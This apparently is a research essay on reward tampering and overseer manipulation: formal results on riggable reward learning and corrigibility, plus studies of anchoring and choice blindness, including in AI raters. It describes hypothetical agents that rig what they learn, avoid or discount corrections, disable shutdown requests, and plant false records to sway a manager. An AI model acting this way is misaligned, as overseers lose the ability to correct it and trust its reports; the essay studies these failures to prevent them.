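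Finally, rewards must be *state-based*, meaning that they may depend on the state of the world but not on which reward function is in force. For example, a company might pay its research assistant a bonus for every week in which the manager leaves the grading scheme alone, because it takes a lack of changes as a sign that nothing is wrong. The assistant then gains from the lack of correction itself, even if it judges its reports by today's scheme. An agent that aims to end up where nobody corrects it has this kind of objective, so optimizing the current reward function doesn't remove its incentive to tamper.

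### Learning the intended reward directly

Perhaps the agent shouldn't treat the implemented reward as its goal at all. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the reward its designers intended, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. It doesn't know $\Theta_*$, so it treats whatever people tell it as evidence:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)\; P(\Theta_*).$$

Here $D$ is the feedback, and $P(D \mid \Theta_*, S, A)$ is the agent's model of how people with given wishes respond after a given action in a given situation. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI helps a person whose goals it must infer, works this way. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) had already used diagrams to compare that proposal with training on a reward model.

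The agent can't change $\Theta_*$, since no arrow runs into it. The agent can affect the feedback, but every path from the feedback to its reward passes through its own later actions, so the feedback is useful to it only as information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, given suitable versions of the three assumptions, the only instrumental goal the agent can have regarding feedback is to make the feedback more informative about the intended reward. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy.

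Suppose the agent at first thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the goal, and the user's answer is right nine times in ten. If the user says "rocks", gathering the two rocks has an expected reward of $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$. If the user says "diamonds", gathering the diamond has an expected reward of 0.8. Each answer is equally likely, so asking is worth 1.2, while acting without asking is worth 0. Forcing the user to say "rocks" is also worth 0 if the agent understands that a forced user would say it whatever they wanted, because the agent then learns nothing from the answer.

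This depends on the agent understanding that forced answers differ from free ones. If its model treated them alike, then after forcing the user to say "rocks" it would become 90% sure that the user wants rocks, estimate its reward at 1.6, and gather rocks for a user who may want diamonds. The agent would have no reason to plan this, because its mistaken model predicts that a forced user will say "diamonds" half the time. But training that reinforces whatever raised the estimated reward would favor forcing, since free answers give an average estimate of only 0.88 when the user wants diamonds.

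The agent can't correct the model from experience because it never observes $\Theta_*$ or the intended reward, so designers have to specify the model. A common proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally toward their goals, but a person under the agent's influence may not. A faulty model can also make the agent dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

An agent with a correct model still has an incentive to get better information. In the example, a method of questioning that made the user's answer certain would be worth 1.5, while simply asking is worth 1.2. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

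Feedback is also harder to keep private when several AIs learn from people at once. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describes two people with different preferences about vaccines, each with an agent that learns by watching them. One agent can poison the other person to stop their feedback, which changes the vaccines that person's agent makes. The feedback isn't private because it affects the world through the other agent. Ward suggests having each agent assume that all people want similar things, which would make the other person's feedback worth observing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this is temporary at best, because the agent will eventually learn all it can and then start manipulating. Ward acknowledges the difficulty in the post, which also includes a proof that if someone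 can make a person behave in any way, regardless of what the person wants, observers can learn nothing about the person's wishes from that behavior.

### An overseer whose beliefs can change

A user who is a tile always gives the same correction. A manager reads the reports, and reading changes the manager. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the assistant's reports in two successive weeks, $r_1$ and $r_2$ their grades, and $\theta_0$ the manager's state of mind at the start. Reading the first report turns $\theta_0$ into $\theta_1$, and reading the second turns $\theta_1$ into $\theta_2$. The reports are squares, the grades are diamonds and the states of mind are circles. Each grade has an arrow from its report and another from the manager's state of mind after reading it. Two of the paths from the first report are

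$$x_1 \to \theta_1 \to r_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 \to \theta_1 \to \theta_2 \to r_2.$$

The diagram for ordinary approval training admits an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's beliefs and preferences. Counting only each report's own grade would remove the path to $r_2$ but leave the path to $r_1$.

The remedies from the grid are hard to apply here. Optimizing the current reward function would mean judging every future report by $\theta_0$. When the reward function is a program, the agent can run it on any future it simulates, but a manager has to read a report to grade it, and has changed by the time the grade arrives. Designers could instead use a prediction of what the original manager would have said. *Agent Incentives* proposes something similar for recommenders, with clicks predicted from a model of the user's original preferences. But if the agent updates to the manager's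 new judgment every week, it also adopts whatever change its last report caused. The agent has no incentive to cause that change, but nothing in its objective limits the change either.

Direct learning depends on $\Theta_*$ having no incoming arrows, and it isn't obvious what $\Theta_*$ is for a manager. If it is what the manager wanted on the first day, the guarantee can hold, but the agent needs an accurate account of how its reports have influenced later grades. If it is what the manager wants now, an arrow runs from the reports to $\Theta_*$ and on to the agent's utility. The agent can then gain by changing what the manager wants, even if it learns honestly what that is. This seems to me the most serious limit of the formal results for overseer-shaping, because they assume a fixed intended task, while the argument concerns people whose wishes change.

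The manager also has both a standard for judging reports and beliefs about the facts. Everitt and colleagues treat false information reaching a reward function as a separate problem from changes to the function. Their remedy for false information is to compute the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, which the agent has reason to keep accurate because it plans with them. For the research assistant, this would mean grading what it believes about a source instead of what it writes. This works only if whoever computes the reward can interpret those beliefs correctly.

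The answer can also depend on how much of the system the diagram includes. In RLHF, developers train the language model against a finished reward model. A diagram of only that stage has no path through anyone's mind, since no person reads the outputs before they are scored. If the developers then collect fresh ratings from people who have been using the model and train it again, a diagram of the whole cycle does have such a path. Carey gives a similar example with Q-learning. An agent drawn as maximizing reward can have an incentive to control the next state, but if the same physical system is drawn as maximizing its own estimate of the reward, its effect on the next state is a side effect.

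A diagram that shows no incentive to influence a variable can also mislead. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that removing the incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the company stops grading the assistant on the manager's opinion and instead grades it on how few follow-up questions the manager asks. A manager who has stopped caring about sources asks fewer questions, so the assistant would have much the same reason to write the persuasive report.

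## Riggable and influenceable reward learning

An assistant that learns its manager's standards on the job is also trying to score well by the standards it has learned. If its own reports affect what it learns, it may be able to steer toward an easier standard. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which motivates agents to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies which ways of learning a reward function allow this manipulation and shows how badly an agent can behave as a result.

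### Two conditions on learning

Suppose an agent acts and observes in turn until it has a complete history $h_n$ of $n$ actions and $n$ observations. A *reward-learning process* $\rho$ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. "Ask the manager and believe the answer" is such a rule, but so is "write a goal on a piece of paper and adopt it", so the definition doesn't require learning in the ordinary sense.

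The agent doesn't know which environment $\mu$ it is in, but it has a prior $\xi$ over the possibilities. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The policy affects this sum in two ways. It changes what happens, and it can also change which reward function scores what happened.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, or the odds of each. The history then matters only as evidence about the environment:

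$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi),$$

where $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the result on average. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$ be the average reward function after a given history. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$ onward,

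$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, explains this condition with a coin. Suppose the agent's goal depends on whether a coin that has already landed shows heads or tails. Looking at the coin is compatible with an unriggable process. The agent will become certain of its goal, but before it looks, each goal is 50% likely. Turning the coin to heads isn't compatible, because the agent then knows in advance which goal it will get.

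Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent collecting evidence about a fixed fact can't expect the evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. The reverse is almost true, but the exceptions cause problems.

### Banker or doctor

The paper's main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child will receive a reward of 10 if told "banker" and 1 if told "doctor". Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

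Suppose the child believes that the parents agree, and that they are equally likely to favor banking or medicine. The process is then uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about what the parents want and asking either of them reveals it.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, her answer makes banking certain, so banking must be right in every world where she gives that answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, the father's answer would make medicine right in this world. They can't both be right, so no fact about the world settles the career.

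Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The process is then riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Ryan Carey, in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested reading the two conditions as statements about treatment effects. In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's decision doesn't change the result in any individual case. In an unriggable one, it may change individual results as long as the changes cancel on average. The example of the independent parents fits this reading because asking the father instead of the mother changes the result from banker to doctor in one world and from doctor to banker in another.

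Changes that cancel on average can still do a lot of damage. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding whether it plays white or black. Its reward function normally gives it a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses deliberately.

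Rohin Shah, summarizing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, gave a more everyday example. Sandra, a student, gets her project deadlines from a teacher she can manipulate. She arranges early deadlines for easy projects and late deadlines for hard ones. The overall mix of early and late deadlines stays the same, so the process counts as unriggable.

### When unriggable processes match uninfluenceable ones

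Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities of each observation and the same average reward function after every history. An agent would therefore behave identically under both. However, the matching process may need a larger set of environments, including some that nobody believes in.

Let $R_B$ and $R_D$ be the banker and doctor reward functions. For the independent parents, one matching process makes the right reward function $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ if both parents say "banker", $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ if both say "doctor", and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ if they disagree. If the child hears "banker" from the mother, the father is equally likely to say either, and the average of the reward functions in those two worlds is exactly $R_B$. The algebra works, but when both parents say "banker", the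 process assigns a reward function that neither of them recommended, and the same is true when both say "doctor".

The follow-up post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more accessible version of the example, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The odds of hearing each answer are the same as with independent parents, but now there is a single fact to learn, the ghost's opinion.

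The two stories lead to different results when the child gets more information. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary, which raises the chance that she will say "banker" to 70%, while the father stays at 50%. Asking the mother is now worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 1 = 7.3$ and asking the father is worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary, by contrast, would change the odds for both parents equally. The post concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process depends on a coincidence, which extra true information tends to destroy. This matters especially for capable agents, since they would usually find such information.

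The theorem shouldn't reassure anyone about the chess player, though. The player's learning process is unriggable, so it has an uninfluenceable counterpart, under which the agent throws exactly the same games. The formal condition is much weaker than the word "uninfluenceable" suggests.

### Giving up reward for certain

A worse problem is that a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower by every standard it might be judged by. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever career follows. The child still asks the mother, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. But by either standard, the child would do better to ask the father and then take the career that standard rewards. That would give 10 points instead of 9 for a banker, and 1 instead of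 0 for a doctor. The child gives up a point to be judged by the more generous standard.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed a higher score under every reward function the learning process could settle on. They prove that an agent that maximizes $V$ never does this when the process is unriggable.

They also prove a converse. A process is riggable exactly when there is some relabeling of its reward functions under which the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabeling leaves alone which histories lead to which answers, and changes only what the answers pay. The proof finds a point where two actions lead to different average reward functions and attaches suitable payoffs to them. For the child, these payoffs would do:

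| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as a banker | 1 | 2 |
| Judged as a doctor | −1 | 0 |

Asking the mother leads to banking and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to medicine and a score of 0. So the child asks the mother, even though the father's column is better in both rows.

The theorem shows that no riggable process is safe whatever rewards are attached to its answers, but it doesn't imply that every riggable agent throws reward away. In the original story, asking the mother carries no penalty, so the child loses no reward by asking her, even though the process is just as riggable.

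Shah's example of Sandra also illustrates the sacrifice. Suppose her best plan is to start the project today, whenever it is due. She instead spends today persuading her teacher to extend the deadline.

### Two agents on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career story into a four-by-three grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning. The money is one step north of the agent's starting square and the stethoscope is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent treats the two functions as equally likely to be right.

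They compared a standard agent, which learns from whichever parent it asks first, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked. They took the mother's answer as correct, so the standard agent has both the score it calculates for itself and its true score by her standard.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
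|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents can work out that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother to hear her answer, because its reward function becomes the banker function only once that answer is in its history. The detour takes four extra turns and lowers its total reward by 0.4 under either reward function, so it is a sacrifice with certainty.

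When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent refuses to ask. Until it asks, half of its reward function is still the banker function, so it values going straight to the money at $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. If it asked, it could earn only the doctor's reward. By the mother's standard, it goes to the wrong square and earns −0.1. An assistant in this position would avoid asking its manager about sources because it could guess the answer.

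When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Judged by his answer, it gets 9.7 or 0.7, which averages 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then it does the wrong job and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

One could work out all of these numbers by hand from the rules of the grid, so the experiment illustrates the definitions more than it tests them. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies without special encouragement. The standard agent's own score doesn't reveal the problem. In two of the four cases it is higher than the counterfactual agent's, even though the standard agent is doing worse in both.

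Small changes can also make a sound process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gets a reward for letting users who know the password into the secret part of a forum. Letting the bot ask users for the password does no harm. But once it can send them other messages, it can earn more reward by telling them the password and then asking for it.

### The reward that would have been written

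Armstrong and colleagues propose a general fix, which they illustrate with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function. They could instead tell it to maximize the reward function that *would have been* written in an hour's time if they had not turned it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

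The general construction takes any learning process $\rho$ and a fixed default policy $\pi$, and asks what the process would have concluded in each environment if the agent had followed the default:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

That conclusion is a fact about the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable regardless of the original process. On the grid, the default policy was to walk three squares east, passing through the mother's square.

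However, somebody has to choose the default, and that choice determines which answer counts as correct. If the researchers had chosen a walk to the father as the default, his answer would have been the correct one. If the default is that nobody turned the agent on, an AI research assistant would aim at the standards of a manager who had never read any of its reports. That manager might still trust a journal that the assistant has since shown to be unreliable.

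The agent also has to estimate what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the causes of the reward function are stable and work the same way in the actual and the imagined world. Unlike direct learning, this approach doesn't require designers to specify how people's feedback relates to their wishes. But it can take a lot of computation, and the agent still has the same reason to extract information.

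A more serious problem for anyone who relies on correction is that the agent may ignore a real one. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can disregard an update that nobody would have made under the default policy. Many corrections are of this kind, because people make them in response to what a system has done. Suppose the manager notices in week five that the assistant has been padding its reports, and adds a rule against padding. If the assistant had never been running, there would have been no padding and probably no rule. An assistant that aims only at the imagined manager's standard therefore has no direct reason to obey the rule, though it may work out that the imagined manager would have disliked padding too.

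Designers can also make a process unriggable by adding a correction that cancels any shift an action would cause in the average reward function. Suppose one action forces the reward function to be $R$, while another leaves it to a coin flip between $R$ and $R'$. With the first action as the default, the corrected reward function after the second action is $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ if the coin selects $R$, and $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ if it selects $R'$. Both actions now give an average of $R$. But an agent with the reward function $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ gains by making things worse according to $R'$, which designers who were unsure between $R$ and $R'$ are unlikely to have intended.

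Shah instead attributes the problem to training the agent to act without also training the rule by which it learns. In his example, a robot infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple and bananas if she eats a banana. Apples are easier for it to pick up, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple, and concludes that she likes apples. His remedy is an assistance game, the setting for direct learning, in which an agent trying to learn what Alice really likes gains nothing by rigging the answer. He adds that bad outcomes are still possible if the prior or the update rule is wrong.

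A bad learning rule can look sensible. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a proper learning process, although the AI may well learn the wrong thing. A process that carefully finds out which guard is honest and then trusts that guard is not a proper one, because the AI can manipulate the result. If it expects the honest guard to say "cake" and finds death easier to supply, it can put off becoming sure which guard is honest, or take control of that guard in the meantime.

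Unriggability also offers limited protection, because it concerns only how the agent arrives at a reward function. Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on the same post. If a process always settles on a reward function that measures how much the agent's teacher smiles, no action can change that result, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, an assistant whose permanent goal is to get high grades from its manager has nothing left to learn about its goal, and so nothing to rig, but it still gains from a manager who is easier to please. Both conditions help only if the reward function itself doesn't depend on the overseer's changeable state of mind.

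### Keeping correction possible

Armstrong and colleagues' closing remark matters more for corrigibility than any of their theorems. They write that a process people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers of an unriggable process have to settle a great deal in advance. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent".

Suppose the manager can relax the rule about sources at any time, and has a 10% chance of doing so after a careful first report and a 60% chance after a persuasive one. The expected standard then depends on the assistant's policy, which is what "riggable" means. The process would be unriggable only if the odds were the same whatever the assistant did, or if the differences happened to cancel out. But people change instructions largely in response to what they see a system do.

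The definition of rigging also covers ordinary teaching. If the assistant already knows that the manager's favorite journal fakes its peer reviews, it can predict that telling the manager will raise the standard, so telling them counts as rigging just as much as lowering the standard would. The assistant can avoid this by aiming from the start at what the manager would want if fully informed, but someone would again have to define that in advance.

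It isn't clear that people's values always exist as a fact for a reward-learning process to learn. In the comments on an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, one participant imagined a pessimist who holds that people's ultimate values don't exist at the start and form through reflection. On that view, a learning process that treats them as an existing fact will learn the wrong values. Another participant replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain is running, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to care how the reflection turned out. The first participant eventually distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time and being in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious ones about the long-run future of the universe. The narrow values plausibly exist from the start, but the ambitious ones probably don't, at least in enough detail to act on, so an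 uninfluenceable process would have no existing ambitious values to learn.

A designer who wants people to be able to correct an agent therefore probably has to accept a riggable process and try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by rigging it. This is possible because the bad behavior comes from the formula for $V$, in which the agent scores its plans by the reward function it will end up with. The rocks-and-diamonds agent that ignored future changes to its reward function had no reason to steer them. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as though nobody will change that process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that outputs the reward function currently installed, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

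Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, builds a similar indifference into nearly any goal. The agent can refuse updates at no cost, so it would be wasteful to go out of its way to prevent them. Its reward for each action is the return it predicts it would get under the original goal *if it refused all updates*, plus a small bonus for accepting them:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

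Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the predicted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and refusing updates, and $i = 1$ means that the agent accepts them. The transformed goal counts only the reward for the current action. In one of Hudson's grids, to reach its target an agent must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, but it could first take a detour to a button that disables such requests. With the transformed goal, the agent goes straight for the target, shuts down if asked, and neither blocks requests nor tries to provoke them.

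This does much to reconcile correction with good incentives, but doesn't remove the incentive to shape an overseer. The transformed goal favors the same actions as the original, apart from accepting updates. If the original goal is to collect high grades from a manager over many weeks, and a persuasive first report raises the later grades, the predicted return still favors the persuasive report. The assistant would accept any correction the manager sent, but it would also have a reason to influence the manager to send fewer.

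## How easily human judgments move: constructed preferences and choice blindness

The weak form of premise 2, that an agent's work can change its overseer's mind, is hardly in doubt. The stronger form is that irrelevant factors can shift people's answers, often without their noticing. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly on people pricing gambles, tasting jam and looking at photographs. Some of the results are solid and others are shaky.

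### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for preferences that people build when asked, from whatever is at hand, including the form of the question. On this view, people often have no stored answer, whereas economists usually assume that people already have preferences and consult them.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning, and the other had the bigger prize. The students chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other bet.

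Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had judged these two bets three times:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose Bet B every time and told Lichtenstein he was satisfied with his bids and choices. The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. But if he acted on all these judgments, somebody could sell him Bet A for 550 points, swap it for Bet B, which he prefers, buy Bet B back for 400, and start again. He would lose 150 points each time.

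Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downward, so a large prize influences prices more than choices.

David Grether and Charles Plott tested preference reversals in experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", as they wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals survived the variations Grether and Plott tried. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so familiarity with betting doesn't seem to prevent it.

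If grades work like prices and comparisons like choices, a manager might choose a cautious report over a more ambitious one when comparing the two, but give the ambitious one a higher grade when grading each one separately. An assistant that had some say in how the company collects feedback could then raise its reward without changing the manager's mind.

### Arbitrary levels, sensible differences

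In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students about six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy the product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase. Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the average offer was $56 among the fifth of students with the highest digits and $16 among the fifth with the lowest.

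The social security number worked as an *anchor*, a number that people consider before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment toward it. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that the overall level of the valuations is more or less accidental but the differences between them make sense.

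They explain it by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Someone who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle has no ready answer when asked whether she would pay $25. If she happens to say yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and she will then say a better bottle must be worth more than $25.

Students might not know what a keyboard costs, so the other experiments used unpleasant experiences that have no market price. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, a second group considered the same choice for 50 cents, and a third considered no price. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and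 the 10-cent group asked for 40. Both groups asked for more to hear longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over the nine rounds.

The effect persisted when Ariely and colleagues made the sounds ten times longer and the payments ten times larger, and when groups of six to eight people bid against each other in auctions to hear the sound. Bids within each group drew closer together, but toward that group's own arbitrary level. Groups that had considered a dollar earned 59 cents a sound, and those that had considered 10 cents earned 8 cents.

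Another experiment tested whether the first anchor matters most. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents for three different sounds, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. At the end, the group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that had started at 90 cents asked for 63, even though the first group had just considered the higher amount.

If grades behave like these prices, a manager's early grades would set the standard for an 8, and later grades would be consistent with it. An assistant would then gain most from influencing the manager in its first few weeks. The experiments lasted only about 25 minutes, though, so they can't show that such a standard would hold for a year.

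The anchor changed the number people attached to the sound, but apparently not how bad they thought the sound was. It made no difference when people ranked the sound against other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and it did not significantly change how many preferred the sound to a painful squeeze of the finger in a vise. So asking raters to compare outputs may protect against anchoring better than asking them for grades.

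### How well the anchoring results have held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, about half the original difference, and the gap was not statistically significant. It appeared only after they capped answers at just over a dollar, as the original experimenters had done.

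Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied that the Bologna study was not a failed replication. Nearly half the students' prices were 10 cents or less, which left the low anchor little room to push them down, and the data were so noisy that they were compatible with an effect larger than the original. Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year and reports that it works.

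Anchoring is reliable when people estimate facts, but Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the studies on preferences as inconsistent. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effects and finds a large overall effect of 0.825 standard deviations, even after correction for publication bias. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate, and the social security experiment has both features.

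The 2003 results also call for caution because journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely co-wrote, one on dishonesty and one on deadlines, over evidence that somebody had fabricated or tampered with data. The second retraction came in September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely has said that the deadlines data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened. The 2003 paper is not among the four that the article lists as retracted or under an expression of concern, but Maniadis and colleagues asked for the original data from its experiment with sounds and learned that they were lost. A statistical test by Simonsohn and colleagues showed that selective reporting was an unlikely explanation for the 2003 results, but such a test can't show that data are genuine. The case for the effect should therefore rest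 mainly on independent replications, which support a real effect of uncertain size.

An AI would have no reason to use random numbers. A research assistant could mention that reports of this kind usually get an 8, a number that looks relevant and comes from a source that seems knowledgeable.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Anchoring influences people before they answer, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, altered the answer afterward. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

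Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including those they reported only afterward, they detected at most 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or unlimited time to choose. Unlimited time helped, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed only 27% of the swaps at once.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons fitted only the photograph they had been handed, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said they had liked the dark hair of the woman now in front of them. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a smile though the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference between explanations of real and false choices in how emotional, detailed or confident they were. Participants questioned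 their own motives in 5% of the false cases, which was more often than in the real ones.

Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, did the same with jam and tea. People tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers, so people explained their choice while sampling the one they had rejected. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

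Opinions can be swapped too, though less easily than jams. In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, the survey form reversed people's answers to moral questions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an immediate detection rate of between a third and a half in this work, and says people defended the reversed positions on contested issues. The detection rate for faces is much lower, which suggests that people keep better track of opinions they have held before.

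These experiments matter most for overseers if the false feedback changes what people choose next, and it seems to. Wu cites a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which swapped preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and a 2013 one by Hall and colleagues in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reviews several studies that found a similar effect in ordinary choices, where people come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, although others dispute this.

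An agent's incentive to shape its overseer's judgment also depends on how long the change lasts. The research assistant would gain from a persuasive first report only if the manager's change of mind lasted more than two weeks. If it wore off sooner, the assistant would do better to write careful reports, or would need an easier way to renew the change.

An AI could do something similar without sleight of hand. Suppose an assistant that keeps the notes on its manager's decisions writes "as you decided in March, a clear summary matters more than full sourcing", when the manager had decided the opposite. The experiments suggest a fair chance that the manager would accept this and might even explain why that decision had been right.

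### The same trick on people who rate AI

Wu tried the swap on raters doing the kind of work that trains language models. Fifty people from the online platform Prolific each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to justify it. Participants pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. One of them had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

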